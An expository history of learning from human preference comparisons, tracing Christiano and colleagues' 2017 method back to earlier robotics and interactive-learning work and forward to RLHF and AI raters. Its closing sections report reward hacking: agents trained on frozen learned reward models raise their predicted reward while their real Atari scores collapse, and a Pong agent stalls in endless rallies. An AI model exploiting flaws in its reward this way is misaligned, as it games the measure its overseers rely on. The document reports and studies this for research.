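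The constant error rate is a small addition. Psychologists use a similar correction, called a lapse rate, when they fit curves to judgments of brightness or loudness. Christiano and colleagues say early experiments showed that it helped, but they did not include it among the parts they removed one at a time to measure their effects. Those tests used a synthetic oracle that never errs, so they could not have shown much about human mistakes.

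### From weighted sums to deep networks

The reward model changed far more than the formula. APRIL's model was a weighted sum of the shares of time the robot spent in each cluster of readings. Christiano and colleagues describe such features as hand-coded. That isn't quite right for APRIL's clusters, but they still described behavior very coarsely.

Akrour and colleagues scored a simple description of each policy's behavior instead of the policy's weights. Their policies were small neural networks, with 37 adjustable numbers, or weights, for the car and 397 for the cancer treatment. In earlier work they had tried to learn the expert's preferences directly from the weights and failed, because a tiny change to a network's weights can produce completely different behavior.

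Wilson and colleagues scored snippets by their distance from the ideal policy's behavior instead of by a weighted sum of rewards. A drawback, according to the survey, is that a meaningful distance is hard to define for many problems. For example, two Atari screens can differ only in the few pixels that show whether the ball is about to get past the paddle.

Kernel methods came next. They compare a new situation with ones the program has already seen, so they can represent curved reward functions that a weighted sum of the raw readings can't. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann centered bump-shaped functions on states the agent had visited and learned a weight for each one. Kupcsik and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a related method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. Both approaches still needed a fairly short list of numbers to describe each situation.

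Christiano and colleagues used deep networks, which on Atari read the last four observations of the game. RankNet had already used a neural network to learn from preferences, and according to the survey, Fürnkranz and colleagues trained one in 2012 to predict which of two actions is better. The 2017 method was new in that it learned a reward for each step from comparisons of video, without features chosen in advance.

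The simulated robot tasks probably didn't need a deep reward model. Christiano and colleagues mention that the true rewards in those tasks are all quadratic functions of the features the agent observes, so a weighted sum that included products of pairs of features could have represented them exactly. The stronger argument for deep reward models comes from Atari.

Deep networks require more comparisons. Wirth and colleagues write in their survey that the 2017 method scales much better and can express more kinds of reward, but needs many preferences. The 2014 method needed between 2 and 30 on its simulated problems, while the 2017 method needed 700 on its robot tasks and 5,500 on each Atari game. The 2017 tasks were also much harder, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of the network, but a model with no built-in knowledge of what matters has to learn it from the comparisons.

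A large network can also memorize its comparisons. Christiano and colleagues hold out about 37% of them when training each network and adjust a penalty on large weights to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

The move to deep networks also lost two advantages of the older models. With a weighted sum, researchers could calculate which sets of weights were still plausible after each answer. This is impractical with deep networks, so the 2017 method trains several reward models and measures how much they disagree. A weighted sum is also easy to interpret. When Akrour and colleagues taught a program to balance a pole in 2014, they could see that the largest weight belonged to the feature nearest the balanced position. Nobody can read a deep reward model this way, and its flexibility gives the policy more errors to exploit.

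### Comparisons against scores

A rater could also score each clip, as Daniel and colleagues' expert had done for robot grasps. Christiano and colleagues say they chose comparisons mainly because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them, especially for the robot tasks and for behaviors such as the backflip. They report no measurements of this consistency.

One experiment tested whether a reward model learns better from comparisons or from scores when both are perfect. In one version, the synthetic oracle picked which of two clips had the higher true reward. In the other, it gave the true total reward for each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number by minimizing the squared error. A score carries more information than a choice, so one might expect the reward model to learn better from scores.

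On the robot tasks, averaged over five runs with 700 labels each, training on comparisons worked much better than training the network to predict each clip's true total reward. Christiano and colleagues think this is because rewards vary so much in size. Suppose three clips have true totals of 1, 2 and 500. Predicting 480 for the third gives a squared error of 400, while swapping the first two gives only 2, so training mostly corrects the error on the large total. With comparisons, the first two clips count as much as any other pair.

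On Atari, neither version was consistently better. The researchers had reduced every Atari reward to little more than its sign, which removed the problem of scale. They couldn't do the same for the robots, because the relative sizes of the rewards matter for learning to move.

This is good evidence that comparisons are a convenient training signal even without a human in the loop, but it doesn't show whether people give comparisons or scores more reliably. The survey reported that Kupcsik and colleagues had found a mixture of the two worked better, and it called for more experiments with human subjects on how to combine them.

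### What safety contributed to the formula

Safety does not seem to have motivated any of these changes to the preference model. The formula, the loss and the sum over steps came from earlier work. The deep network let the reward model handle harder tasks, and the 10% assumption is a sensible correction for careless clicks. Christiano and colleagues explain each choice by how well it fits the raters' behavior or how well it scales.

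A designer worried mainly about safety might have started with misjudgments that raters share, which don't cancel out as comparisons accumulate the way random slips tend to. If 70% of raters prefer a clip that only looks good, the basic formula fits best when that clip's predicted reward is higher by log(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85, and collecting more answers only makes this wrong estimate more precise. Christiano had raised this danger in his essay on approval-directed agents, but the 2017 formula has no term for it.

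### How well the formula fits real raters

For language models, the reward model usually gives one score to a whole response, so no sum is needed, but the loss is otherwise the one above. Lambert calls the formula a "useful approximation" of human preferences that often works well. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats it as a local approximation and lists other influences on raters' answers, including fatigue, unclear instructions, expertise and disagreement about values. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) raises the broader concern that RL inherited from control engineering the assumption that a reward is stable, while people's preferences drift. Lambert's textbook adds that preferences can shift during a long labeling session, although the model is fitted as if every answer were independent.

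The 2026 review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* lists two ways people violate the model. First, their preferences can be circular. A rater might prefer the flip with the neater landing unless the other flip is much higher. Suppose flip A is low and neat, C is high and messy, and B is in between. The rater prefers A to B and B to C, because the heights are close, but prefers C to A because C is so much higher. The rater has followed a clear rule, yet the best fit to these three answers gives all three flips the same score.

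The formula also rules out milder inconsistencies. If people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, multiplying the odds gives 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5, which means they should choose A over C 78% of the time. Even the looser family of models that includes Thurstone's requires at least 70%. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested this looser requirement on the choices of language models, and nearly every combination of language model and dataset failed by more than chance could explain. This matters most for developers who use a language model in place of human raters, and it doesn't show how often people fail the same test.

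Statisticians have proved that the standard fit recovers the true scores when the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) drops that assumption and studies what the fit recovers from an arbitrary set of comparisons. A more practical test of a reward model is whether high rewards go with good results after training, and a formula that describes raters badly can still pass it.

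The second violation is that raters differ. The review cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons alone can't identify the different types of rater in a group. Suppose half the raters rank three clips A, B, C from best to worst and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 if the halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, although everyone now puts A in the middle instead of B. If each person compares only one pair, no number of answers can distinguish these two cases, but one person's ranking of all three clips would.

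The 2017 experiments had a mild version of this problem. Several contractors could label the same Atari run, and the reward model treated their answers as if they came from one person. On most games, human comparisons worked about as well as the oracle's, or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues list inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason for the worse results.

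## Who makes the comparisons and what they are shown

Before 2017, researchers in preference-based RL usually called the person who compared behaviors "the expert", and often replaced that person with a program. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who knew neither the simulated robots nor the algorithm, and the agent kept training while they answered. The second possible novelty is this asynchronous querying of non-expert raters at scale, which combines several practices with separate histories.

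### A few dozen answers from an expert

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag wrote in *Interactive Robot Education* that a preference-based method must work with a few dozen judgments to be usable. Their methods stayed within that limit. APRIL needed about 15 rankings of whole trajectories, each covering up to 1,000 steps of driving or a full year of simulated cancer treatment. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour and colleagues needed two comparisons to balance a pole, 15 to keep a simulated bicycle upright, and 30 to reach a goal on a grid of 25 squares. Teaching the humanoid robot Nao to reach a target pose, such as a raised hand, took 10 comparisons when 13 states described the robot's situation and 24 when 20 did. To reduce the user's effort, they showed only one new attempt at a time, which the user compared with their memory of the best earlier one.

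Most of these answers came from programs. *Interactive Robot Education* includes a trial in which the researchers themselves gave the answers. A small robot with a camera had to find its way to another robot whose lights were on. After each attempt, the expert touched a sensor on the robot's front for "better" or on its back for "worse", and put it back at the start. After five answers, the robot had learned to reach its target in all five runs. In one run, the expert gave a wrong answer on the third attempt, and the robot recovered one attempt later.

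The researchers had reduced what the robot could see to 16 situations and given it five moves, so it had little to learn. The robot also did nothing while it waited for an answer. Akrour and colleagues wrote in 2014 that this kind of method "still assumes dedicated experts" who take the time to watch and who rank reliably. Wirth and colleagues list use by non-experts among the field's aims.

### Teachers who were not experts

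Lay people had been training agents for years by then, mostly by giving rewards. Nine people trained Tetris players with TAMER, and 19 trained a simulated car to climb a hill. Knox and Stone told them nothing about the learning algorithm. At least a quarter of the Tetris trainers could not program. Four of the car trainers had no computer science background, and their agents did as well as those of the other fifteen or slightly better. This small sample shows no sign that teaching required technical knowledge. Knox and Stone also describe an earlier agent by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal, which learned in a virtual kitchen from the sum of a trainer's rewards and the environment's.

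A much earlier experiment, described in *Cobot* by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, placed a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world. Every few minutes Cobot did something sociable, such as raising a topic or introducing two users to each other, and anyone present could reward or punish it. It also counted a hug as mild approval and a spank as mild disapproval. Between May and October 2000 it took 63,123 such actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every 20 actions.

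Cobot's average reward fell over those five months as users grew bored with behavior they had once liked and satisfied users stopped giving feedback, so Isbell and colleagues did not conclude that Cobot was getting worse. A handful of users did much of the training. So that they would not dominate, Cobot learned each user's preferences separately and mixed those of whoever was in the room.

The largest of these studies, *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016), came a year before the work of Christiano and colleagues. In it, 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam trained TAMER agents to play a version of Super Mario. Visitors trained better agents when the program showed them how their agent was doing relative to other people's. Their feedback increased briefly and then fell sharply, as trainers' feedback had in Tetris, where most stopped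 after about five games.

These people gave rewards, but in web search, comparisons from non-experts were common. The judges who rated results for RankNet graded one page at a time, but search companies also had their users' clicks. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Thorsten Joachims treated clicks as comparisons. Someone who skips the first two results and clicks the third probably prefers the third to the other two. Yisong Yue and Joachims later mixed the results of two ranking functions into one list and used clicks to choose between the functions, and Akrour and colleagues cite that work as related to their own. By 2008 researchers were also paying workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to judge whether pages were relevant.

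In another robotics variant, Jain and colleagues (2013) let a user either re-rank the movements a robot proposed or correct one of them directly. Akrour and colleagues describe this as leaving the user to find new behavior, which makes the robot less likely to get stuck. It also requires more of the user than picking a clip does.

Non-expert teachers, large numbers of teachers and comparisons from the public had all been used before 2017, but no single system had combined them to train an agent. The rater pool therefore counts as *enlarged*, though that label barely fits the number of people, since the museum study had far more teachers than the 2017 experiments could have needed.

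### What a contractor did in 2017

A contractor signed up for a time slot in a spreadsheet, opened a web page and saw two clips side by side. The left and right arrow keys chose a clip, the up key marked a tie and the down key meant "can't tell". Each answer took 3 to 5 seconds on average. At that speed, 700 comparisons take under an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that the 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game took about five hours.

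Each Atari clip was 25 steps long, or 1.7 seconds, and the contractors saw only about half a percent of an agent's training in total.

Storing clips let the agent continue without waiting for human answers, because an answer about a recorded clip applies to that clip however late it arrives. A TAMER trainer reacts to live behavior, so the program must estimate which actions each key press refers to. In the car task, the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so Knox and Stone spread each signal over the two or three actions the car had taken between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier.

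Cobot accepted feedback at any time while it was acting, and a TAMER agent can keep playing from its model after the trainer leaves, but neither learns anything new without more feedback. APRIL's agent improves its policy against a learned model of the expert, then stops for the next ranking. The 2017 agent kept learning from the reward model between answers, for about a day per Atari game, while the reward model kept changing. No earlier system described here updated its policy and its reward model at the same time, so this part of the pipeline has the best claim to be new. The reason was practical, since deep RL needed too much experience for an agent to pause for every answer.

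### Why the clips were short

Wilson and colleagues introduced short clips, showing ten steps of behavior on most tasks and 300 on a simulated bicycle, or a few seconds of riding. They objected that Akrour and colleagues' 2011 method needed trajectories long enough to show how much time a policy spends in each situation. Akrour and colleagues partly agreed, writing in the APRIL paper that an expert may dislike a trajectory because of one fragment of it and that they hoped to learn preferences over fragments later.

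Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues did, using less than ten times as much human time. If so, judging a pair of clips took less than a tenth as long as judging a whole trajectory. The human time for Akrour and colleagues has to be a guess, since a program did most of the judging, but clips were surely faster to judge. Comparing 5,500 pairs of two-minute games, watching both games of a pair at once, would have taken a contractor 183 hours instead of five.

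Christiano and colleagues also tried showing the oracle single frames instead of clips on the robot tasks, and the reward model learned much less from each comparison. With longer clips, it learned more per clip but less per frame, so the best length depended on how long people needed to answer. Raters took a while to work out what was happening in very short clips, but past a certain length, their answering time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips for which this was true.

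For example, suppose a rater needs two seconds to get oriented and then watches the whole clip. The rater spends two seconds on a single frame and sees one moment. A 1.5-second clip takes 3.5 seconds and shows 15 to 60 steps. A 30-second clip takes 32 seconds, and the rater has to judge everything that happened in it with one answer.

The choice of clip length was based on money and attention, and someone with no interest in safety would have made the same choice. A designer worried about agents that look good in a short clip but do harm over a longer period would have had a reason to pay for some longer clips, but Christiano and colleagues used one length per task.

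Clips were also harder to compare when they started from different situations. Wilson and colleagues could start both clips in a pair from the same state because they assumed a simulator that could be set to any state and a way to pick sensible ones. For a body with dozens of joints, a random state is usually one the robot would never reach. So the 2017 contractors had to ignore the starting position, and their instructions for Atari were not to worry about "how the agent got into the situation it is in".

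### The instruction sheet

Contractors compared the clips using written criteria. The general rule was to pick the clip "in which better things happen", and a guide for each task explained what counted as better.

For Hopper, the first criterion is that the body moves to the right, and if two clips are roughly tied on that, the one with the higher body wins. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the first criterion is standing upright, and speed to the right breaks ties. In BeamRider, shooting an enemy ship is "good" and getting shot is "very bad". A clip that begins after the agent has died counts as average play, but a clip that might show the death is definitely bad.

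The sheet's most exact rule is for Reacher, an arm that should keep its tip on a target. Being near the target for part of the clip and far from it for the rest is worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. This rule specifies the shape of a reward function in English, since it fits a penalty on the square of the distance but not a penalty on the distance itself. An arm that spends half the clip at distance 1 and half at distance 5 has the same average distance as an arm that stays at 3, but its average squared distance is 13 instead of 9.

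This weakens the idea that the 2017 experiments captured what people want. For the benchmark tasks, the researchers wrote down a known objective and tested whether a reward model could recover it from contractors' comparisons. They had little choice if they wanted to score the result against the true reward, because a contractor's preference for graceful hopping over fast hopping would have counted as an error. But the "non-experts" were applying criteria that experts had chosen.

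The criteria did not always fit the statistical model. Hopper's rule considers height only when two clips are roughly tied on distance. This can produce circular preferences, as can choosing the neater flip unless the other is much higher, and no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce such preferences. They were probably too rare to matter.

Knox and Stone had given their trainers a different kind of advice, mostly about how to teach. If the Tetris player never did what a trainer wanted, the trainer was to punish more and reward less until it did, then reward heavily. They told AI students to train the player "to your preference", but offered vodka or a dinner to whoever's agent scored best over ten games, which gave the students a reason to prefer high scores. Both projects had judges get to know the task by trying it themselves. The car trainers first drove the car until they had a good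 idea of the fastest route, and the Atari contractors had to play each game for five minutes.

### Human answers against perfect ones

Comparing the contractors' answers with a synthetic oracle's shows how much their mistakes reduced efficiency. On the robot tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient. Contractors supplied them for six of the eight tasks, and one of the researchers labeled the other two, Reacher and Half-Cheetah, because time was short. On most Atari games, 5,500 human answers often did about as well as 3,300 perfect answers from the oracle, so a human answer was very roughly 60% as useful as an oracle's.

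Human comparisons worked worst on Qbert. The agent trained on the oracle's judgments of clips of the same length eventually came close to ordinary RL, though slowly, so 1.7-second clips held enough information to learn from. Christiano and colleagues suspect that people found the clips confusing. Akrour (2024), in *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, a retrospective talk on the field, attributes the poor result to the game being too abstract. Under either explanation, the clip length that saved the most time overall or the five minutes of practice was a poor choice for Qbert.

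People beat the oracle on Ant and Enduro. On Enduro, people rewarded progress toward passing a car, while the oracle, like the game's score, counted only cars passed, and an agent that moves at random hardly ever passes one. On Ant, the gain apparently came from asking people to prefer upright robots. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was cruder and worked less well. The advantage of human feedback on Ant therefore came partly from a well-written instruction, which the researchers might also have turned into code.

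### When raters keep their own hours

Christiano and colleagues wanted answers to arrive quickly at first and gradually slow as training went on. The oracle could follow this schedule exactly, but contractors answered in bursts. On Hopper, one contractor departed from the usual schedule, and the agent's progress became irregular.

Answering comparisons in a burst is a problem because the clips come from whatever the agent is doing at the time. If someone answers 300 comparisons in one sitting, most of them may show the same clumsy way of hopping. The reward model is then trained mostly on clumsy hopping, and the agent trains for hours afterward on behavior that nobody has judged. Christiano and colleagues gave this as one possible reason human answers did worse than the oracle's on Atari, and expected a better system for outsourcing labels to help.

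The server also sometimes ran out of clips because the raters were faster than the agent, and the raters then had to wait a minute and refresh the page. Rating and training ran separately, so neither had to wait for the other at every step, but they still had to keep roughly the same pace.

### What the labels cost, and to whom

Christiano and colleagues estimate that one Atari run cost about $25 for a day of training, on a rented machine with one graphics processor at about $700 a month, and about $36 for five hours of labor at the US minimum wage. They conclude that there is little left to gain from reducing the number of labels. On these figures, halving the labels would cut the total from $61 to $43, and even with free labels it would be $25.

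The budget leaves out the time spent writing instructions, practicing games and waiting for clips, and it assumes pay at the minimum wage. Even so, Christiano and colleagues call their results the first evidence that learning from preferences can be scaled up economically to state-of-the-art RL systems. They treated money as the scarce resource, whereas earlier work by Akrour and colleagues had been concerned with the patience of one particular person.

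Akrour calls the 2017 work a large-scale study with non-expert contractors, and disagrees with its idea of what counts as little feedback. Methods that use deep networks still needed 500 or more answers in 2024, which he considers unrealistic. His own project would help farmers decide when to plant, water and fertilize. Each farmer weighs yield, cost and effort differently, so contractors can't supply a farmer's preferences. He adds that spreading the labels for one agent over several people defeats the purpose of personalization. Isbell and colleagues had kept the feedback from their 254 users separate for much the same reason.

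Each is right about its own case. Contractors can replace the user only when someone can explain the goal to them in a page of English.

 The goals of the benchmark tasks met that condition. A farmer's trade-offs mostly don't.

The safety motive *reframed* this part of the work, mainly through vocabulary. Christiano and colleagues call the person who answers an "overseer", where Akrour and colleagues wrote "expert" or "user", and they describe their saving as a reduction in the cost of human oversight. "Overseer" suggests someone who could catch a system misbehaving, but the contractors saw under two seconds of behavior at a time, could not stop the agent, and were told to judge only what they saw.

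### Raters for language models

Labelers were managed more formally once the method moved to language models. In OpenAI's 2020 work on summarization, Stiennon and colleagues kept in close contact with their labelers. For *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors using a screening test that covered, among other things, how well candidates recognized harmful text. The contractors went through onboarding, received long written instructions and could ask researchers questions in a chat room.

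A contractor ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt instead of choosing between two. Ranking four responses gives six pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the reward model gets many comparisons from responses the labeler reads only once. Like the use of short clips, this saves labelers time, because reading is the slow part of comparing text. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one labeler because of cost.

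Ouyang and colleagues also say whose preferences shape the model: the labelers', their own, since they wrote the labeling instructions, and those of the customers who sent the prompts. Hopper's behavior in 2017 also depended on the preferences of the people who trained it, but there it hardly mattered whose they were. When a prompt asks a language model for something harmful, the response depends on whether the instructions rank helpfulness above harmlessness or the reverse.

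Anthropic took a looser approach the same year in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Bai, Jones and colleagues. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the better of two replies at each turn, and the researchers largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The resulting comparisons were noisy, with workers and researchers agreeing only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

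Bai and colleagues collected about 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and, separately, about 42,000 in conversations where workers tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and marked which reply was more harmful. Safety, rather than the cost of labels, motivated the second task, which had no counterpart in the 2017 experiments. Ordinary conversations contain few of the situations the researchers were worried about, so workers had to create them on purpose.

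### Models as raters

By the end of 2022 Anthropic had replaced the people who compared replies for harmlessness with a language model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues gave the model two replies and a written principle, such as a request to choose the less harmful one, and used its choice as the label. They produced about 183,000 harmlessness comparisons this way and kept human labels for helpfulness. For harmlessness, people now supplied only a short list of principles, which the model used as contractors had used their instruction sheets.

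Cost and safety are both reasons to have a model make the comparisons. A model answers faster and more cheaply than a person, and nobody has to read disturbing text all day. Bai and colleagues also wanted to learn how AI could help supervise AI systems that might one day outperform people. The 2017 oracle also took the place of a person, but it had access to the true reward, which a language model rating replies does not.

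*RLAIF* (2023), by Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, compared human and AI raters on summarization. People preferred both trained models' summaries to the starting model's about equally often, over 70% of the time. The researchers estimated that a label from a model cost less than a tenth as much as one from a person. The cost gap has grown since. Lambert estimates in his textbook that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and one from a strong language model less than a cent.

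More of the human work now consists of writing criteria, checking samples of the model's judgments, and answering questions that need a doctor or a programmer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, replaces comparisons entirely with written criteria. Each prompt has its own list, a language model checks a reply against it, and the weighted result is the reward. In the paper's experiments, a model also drafted the criteria.

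Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels are consistent but biased. Buying more labels reduces noise but not bias, and model labels are cheap enough to buy in large numbers.

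## Which comparisons are asked for, and when

Each comparison takes a person's time, so it matters which pairs people see and when. Akrour and colleagues put much of their effort into choosing the next comparison, because their users would make only a few dozen. Christiano and colleagues asked for thousands and chose them more crudely. They said more about timing, arguing that an agent that keeps getting feedback on its current behavior can't go on exploiting mistakes in the reward model. This is the closest they come to a safety argument for any part of their algorithm.

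### Asking about the behavior that might turn out best

In APRIL, the expert always compares a new demonstration with the best one so far, so choosing a question means choosing what the robot tries next. Akrour and colleagues saw a problem with choosing the behavior that the current model of the expert rates highest. The model is a weighted sum in which a cluster of readings that the robot has never entered has a weight of zero, so this choice doesn't encourage the robot to try anything new. Their 2011 method addressed this with a bonus for differing from earlier demonstrations.

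APRIL replaced the bonus with a rule that Viappiani and Boutilier had developed for online recommendation. Instead of a single set of weights w, the rule considers every set that agrees with the answers so far. If u is the new demonstration and u* the best one so far, the expected utility of selection is

EUS(u) = average over w of max(w·u, w·u*)

where w·u is the value of demonstration u under the weights w. The maximum is there because the expert will keep whichever demonstration is better.

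Suppose the best demonstration so far comes from a robot that hops half the time and stands still the other half. Two sets of weights, A and B, fit the expert's answers equally well. Both assign a weight of 10 to hopping and 0 to standing still. The robot has never spun, so the answers give no information about spinning, and A assigns it a weight of 18 while B assigns it 2.

| Demonstration | Value under A | Value under B | Average value | EUS |
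|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hops 50% of the time (best so far) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hops 60% of the time | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Spins 50% of the time | 9 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

A rule based on average value would show the expert a little more hopping, while one based on expected utility of selection would show the spin. If A is right, the expert picks the spin and the robot has a behavior worth 9. If B is right, the robot goes back to hopping, which is worth 5, and has used only one question. The average of the two outcomes is 7.

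Akrour and colleagues could not average over every possible set of weights, so APRIL also works with two hypotheses. For each candidate, it fits the weights once as if the expert had preferred the new demonstration (w⁺) and once as if the expert had preferred the old one (w⁻). The score is

(w⁺·u) / F⁺ + (w⁻·u*) / F⁻

where F is the penalty left over after each fit. An answer that is hard to reconcile with earlier answers leaves a larger penalty and so counts for less. The robot then searches for the policy with the highest score, averaged over several simulated runs, and demonstrates it.

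They also tested the rule without a robot, on 1,000 random points, with a hidden set of weights in place of the expert. Its results came close to those of a much slower estimate that sampled 10,000 sets of weights. Its advantage over picking points at random shrank as the number of features grew from 10 to 100, which suggested it might not work well with a neural network.

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), roboticists who kept choosing questions this carefully, point out in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that the person has to wait while the program works out the next question. They computed ten questions at once and chose ones that differed from one another, because the ten most informative questions tend to be nearly identical. But the program then can't use the answer to one question to choose another in the same batch. In the worst case covered by their proof, the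 program learns from only one question in each batch.

Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, report that participants in an earlier study complained about the speed. Like APRIL, their method represents reward as a weighted sum of a fairly short list of features. It looks for questions whose answers should most reduce uncertainty about the weights.

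### Three reward models that disagree

The 2017 agent trains as usual and does not try behaviors in order to ask about them. The program draws pairs of clips from what the agent happened to do, ten times as many as the raters will see. Three reward models each predict the probability that a rater would prefer the first clip in a pair, and the raters see the pairs with the highest variance among the three predictions. Each model trains on its own random sample of the comparisons, so the models should differ most where there are few comparisons to learn from.

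For example, predictions of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 have a variance of about 0.11, so the program would probably send that pair to a rater. Predictions of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have a variance of zero because all three models rate the clips as equally good, even though 0.5 is the most uncertain prediction possible.

Christiano and colleagues credit Daniel and colleagues' work on robot grasping with a similar approach. They call their own version a crude approximation and say, citing APRIL, that they would ideally estimate how useful each answer would be. They knew of this older rule but left it to future work.

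With a deep network, the older rule would have required solving a full RL problem before each question, to find the policy that scores highest under that rule. At about a day per Atari training run, 30 questions would take a month and 5,500 would take 15 years.

In his 2024 talk, Akrour calls the simpler approach one of three "main concessions" that brought preference-based RL to deep networks, and he raises a doubt about each.

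- The program takes its questions passively from stored behavior, which may not be varied enough.
- Three networks stand in for a proper estimate of uncertainty, and may not capture it.
- The program selects the pairs with the most disagreement, which may explore too much.

The third doubt is that the reward models may disagree most about questions whose answers don't matter. Suppose they agree that hopping is far better than falling, but disagree about whether falling forward or backward is worse. A pair of falls would then produce the most disagreement. Showing either fall would not raise the expected utility of selection, since neither could replace the hop.

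Christiano and colleagues tested choosing pairs by disagreement against choosing them at random, using a synthetic oracle to answer the queries. They averaged the results over five runs for the robot tasks and three for the Atari games. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement made the agent perform worse.

A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), three of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, went back to random pairs in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They report that choosing pairs by disagreement did no better than choosing at random and slowed down updates to the reward model. They also trained a single reward model instead of three. Within six years, the careful selection rule of 2012 had been replaced by a crude one and then by random choice. The first change was made to reduce computation and the second because of disappointing results, and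 neither was made for safety reasons.

### Asking about what the agent does now

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for the disappointing results. Many later methods store the agent's past experience and train on it repeatedly to reduce the number of steps needed in the environment. They also take the clips for people to compare from this store. Hu and colleagues tested one such method, PEBBLE, on a simple task in which an agent moves to a goal on a flat square. Whether PEBBLE chose pairs at random or by disagreement, many of the clips showed places the current policy no longer visited. Comparisons of these clips may have improved the reward model overall, but they did little to help the agent at that stage of training.

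Hu and colleagues' remedy is to pick clips at random from recent trajectories, usually the last ten, using a single reward model. They also train the policy more heavily on recent experience, and the method needed both changes to work well. On six simulated walking, running and standing tasks, it beat PEBBLE and the newer SURF, which both chose questions by disagreement, with the same number of answers. Results got worse when 20% or 50% of the questions were drawn from all stored experience instead.

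This can't be why choosing comparisons by disagreement sometimes hurt in 2017. The 2017 agent learned only from fresh experience, so the comparisons were always of recent behavior, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such methods don't have the problem. Ibarz and colleagues drew random pairs from each new round of training, which is nearly the rule Hu and colleagues arrived at five years later.

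Akrour accepts that choosing comparisons by disagreement explores too much, but worries that the new rule explores too little. Two clips from the same policy differ only by chance, so people may find them hard to rank. Hu and colleagues used a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward, however small the gap. If people follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they would pick the better of two clips worth 5.0 and 5.1 only 52% of the time.

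### Two reasons to keep asking

Older methods also collected comparisons during training. In APRIL, each of the expert's rankings determines what the robot demonstrates next, so the expert could not have given them all in advance. Akrour and colleagues needed so few rankings because they collected them during training.

Christiano and colleagues had a similar practical reason. A reward model needs many comparisons at the start, before it knows anything, and more later as the agent reaches new situations. On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed clips from an untrained policy. On Atari, the first 500 did. After that, the program asked at a rate proportional to

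5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

where T is the number of steps the Atari agent has trained for. The rate is down to half after 5 million steps and to one eleventh after 50 million. The Atari reward model also trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, so that new answers would carry enough weight.

The second reason, given in the introduction, is that collecting feedback while the agent trains "prevents it from exploiting weaknesses of the learned reward function". The evidence is an experiment in which a synthetic oracle gave all its answers at the beginning of training. The agents did poorly, and some behaved bizarrely. In Pong, a video game version of table tennis, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

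The likely cause is that an untrained Pong agent misses most balls and hardly ever scores. From the early clips, the reward model would have learned that losing a point is bad but very little about winning one. If the model gives −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else, no policy can get more reward than one that keeps the rally going forever.

The experiment is weak evidence of exploitation. The Pong agent played the way the reward model rewarded, but that model captured only half of the game. The agent didn't find a flaw that made bad play look good. Christiano and colleagues also changed two things at once, because early comparisons stop following the policy and also come entirely from clumsy play. To separate these effects, one could take a reward model already trained on skilled play, stop updating it, and train a new agent on it.

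### What happens when the feedback stops

Ibarz and colleagues ran that test on nine Atari games. Their agents first imitated a human expert's recorded games, then trained for 50 million steps on a reward model that received 6,800 comparisons along the way. For each game, the researchers froze the reward model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent for 50 million steps.

Training a new agent on a finished, frozen reward model did not produce a significantly better agent in any of the nine games, though it should be easier than learning from a model that starts out poor. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse, and its predicted reward climbed while its real score collapsed. The frozen models for these games came from successful training, in which agents that kept receiving feedback averaged about 35,000 points on Hero, 3,000 on Montezuma's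 Revenge and 52,000 on Private Eye.

In these games, an agent has to explore for a long time to find any points. Ibarz and colleagues think the flaw is partly in the timing of the learned reward. Their reward models matched the real score well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that comes slightly too early or too late.

They found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped. They compare continued feedback to adversarial training, in which a network learns from examples designed to fool it. Once the policy uses an exploit often enough, the exploit shows up in clips, a rater marks it down, and the reward model changes. With continued feedback, they still saw real scores drop while predicted reward rose, especially when some answers were wrong, but the drops were temporary.

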